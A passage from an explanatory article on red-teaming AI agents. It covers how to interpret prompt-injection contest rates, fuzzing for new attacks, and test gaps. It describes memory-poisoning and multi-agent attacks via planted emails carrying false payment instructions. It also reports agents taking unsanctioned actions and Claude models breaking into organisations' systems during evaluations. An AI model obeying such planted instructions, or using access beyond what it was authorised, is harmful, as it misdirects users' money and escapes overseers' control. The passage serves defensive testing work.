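The conditions lowered the rate in some ways and raised it in others. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also hid the harmful action from the user, so an agent that openly sent a resignation letter would have counted as resisting. When the organisers counted every harmful action, hidden or not, the rates for the most robust models were 1–3%. But participants could see the whole conversation and the exact tool call they had to cause, which an outsider rarely can. The organisers had also switched off extended reasoning for most models,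 including Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5, so its rate is mainly useful as an example of how to read such figures.

Test results also depend on the safeguards around the model. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that the public platform offers models with their guardrails on, while private tests for developers sometimes use models without them. According to the developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*, the October contest attacks production harnesses. A rate from that contest would describe a model with its harness and safeguards, so a developer couldn't assume that the same model would do as well in another agent.

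### What fuzzing is good for

An automated search is often the easiest way to find out that a repair has failed. Nasr and colleagues' search needed a median of 13 attempts for its first success against the unprotected Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 14 when Prompt Sandwiching was in place. A developer could have learned in an afternoon that this defence hardly slowed the attacker.

A fuzzer can also run again after every change, with the same tasks and budget, which would be impractical with 500 people. It should search for new attacks on the repaired agent instead of only replaying attacks that worked before the repair, since AgentVigil's old attacks made one defence look much stronger than it was. Each confirmed hijacking gives the developer a specific fault to study.

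Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. This is especially important in a retest, where real successes may be rare. In one experiment, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating the same text, without finding a real weakness.

### What the usual tests leave out

Most of the tests described so far are short. In the competition with 13 models, the injection appeared at the end of a prepared conversation, and the agent had one turn to respond. A working assistant may handle dozens of messages in a session, and an instruction that it ignored at first could influence it later. An attacker could also build trust over several emails. A clean result from single-turn tests doesn't rule out either possibility.

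Testers can easily miss attacks through stored memory because they restore the environment after each run. If a planted email writes a false payment address into the assistant's memory, the restoration deletes the address before the assistant can use it. To test memory, the tester has to plant the email in one session, give the assistant an ordinary task in a later session, and only then restore the environment. The success check also has to cover harm in the later session.

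Testing agents separately can miss failures that occur when they work together. Suppose one agent summarises incoming mail and another pays invoices. Both could pass their own tests, because the first has no payment tool and the second never reads outside mail. But the first might copy a false payment instruction from a planted email into its summary, and the second might act on it. To catch this, the tester needs to send the planted email to the first agent and check the bank account after the second has run.

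Agents can cause harm without an attacker. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). The Claude models that broke into three organisations' systems during Anthropic's evaluations weren't following planted instructions either. A fuzzer that checks only whether the agent carried out the injection task would record such runs as successful resistance.

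To find these failures, testers can give the agent ordinary tasks with no hostile input, including some that it can't complete within its permissions. They should then compare everything it did with what the user had authorised. For example, a tester could ask the email assistant to send a file that it isn't allowed to open. The assistant should tell the user that it can't, and the tester should check whether it looked for another way to get the file.
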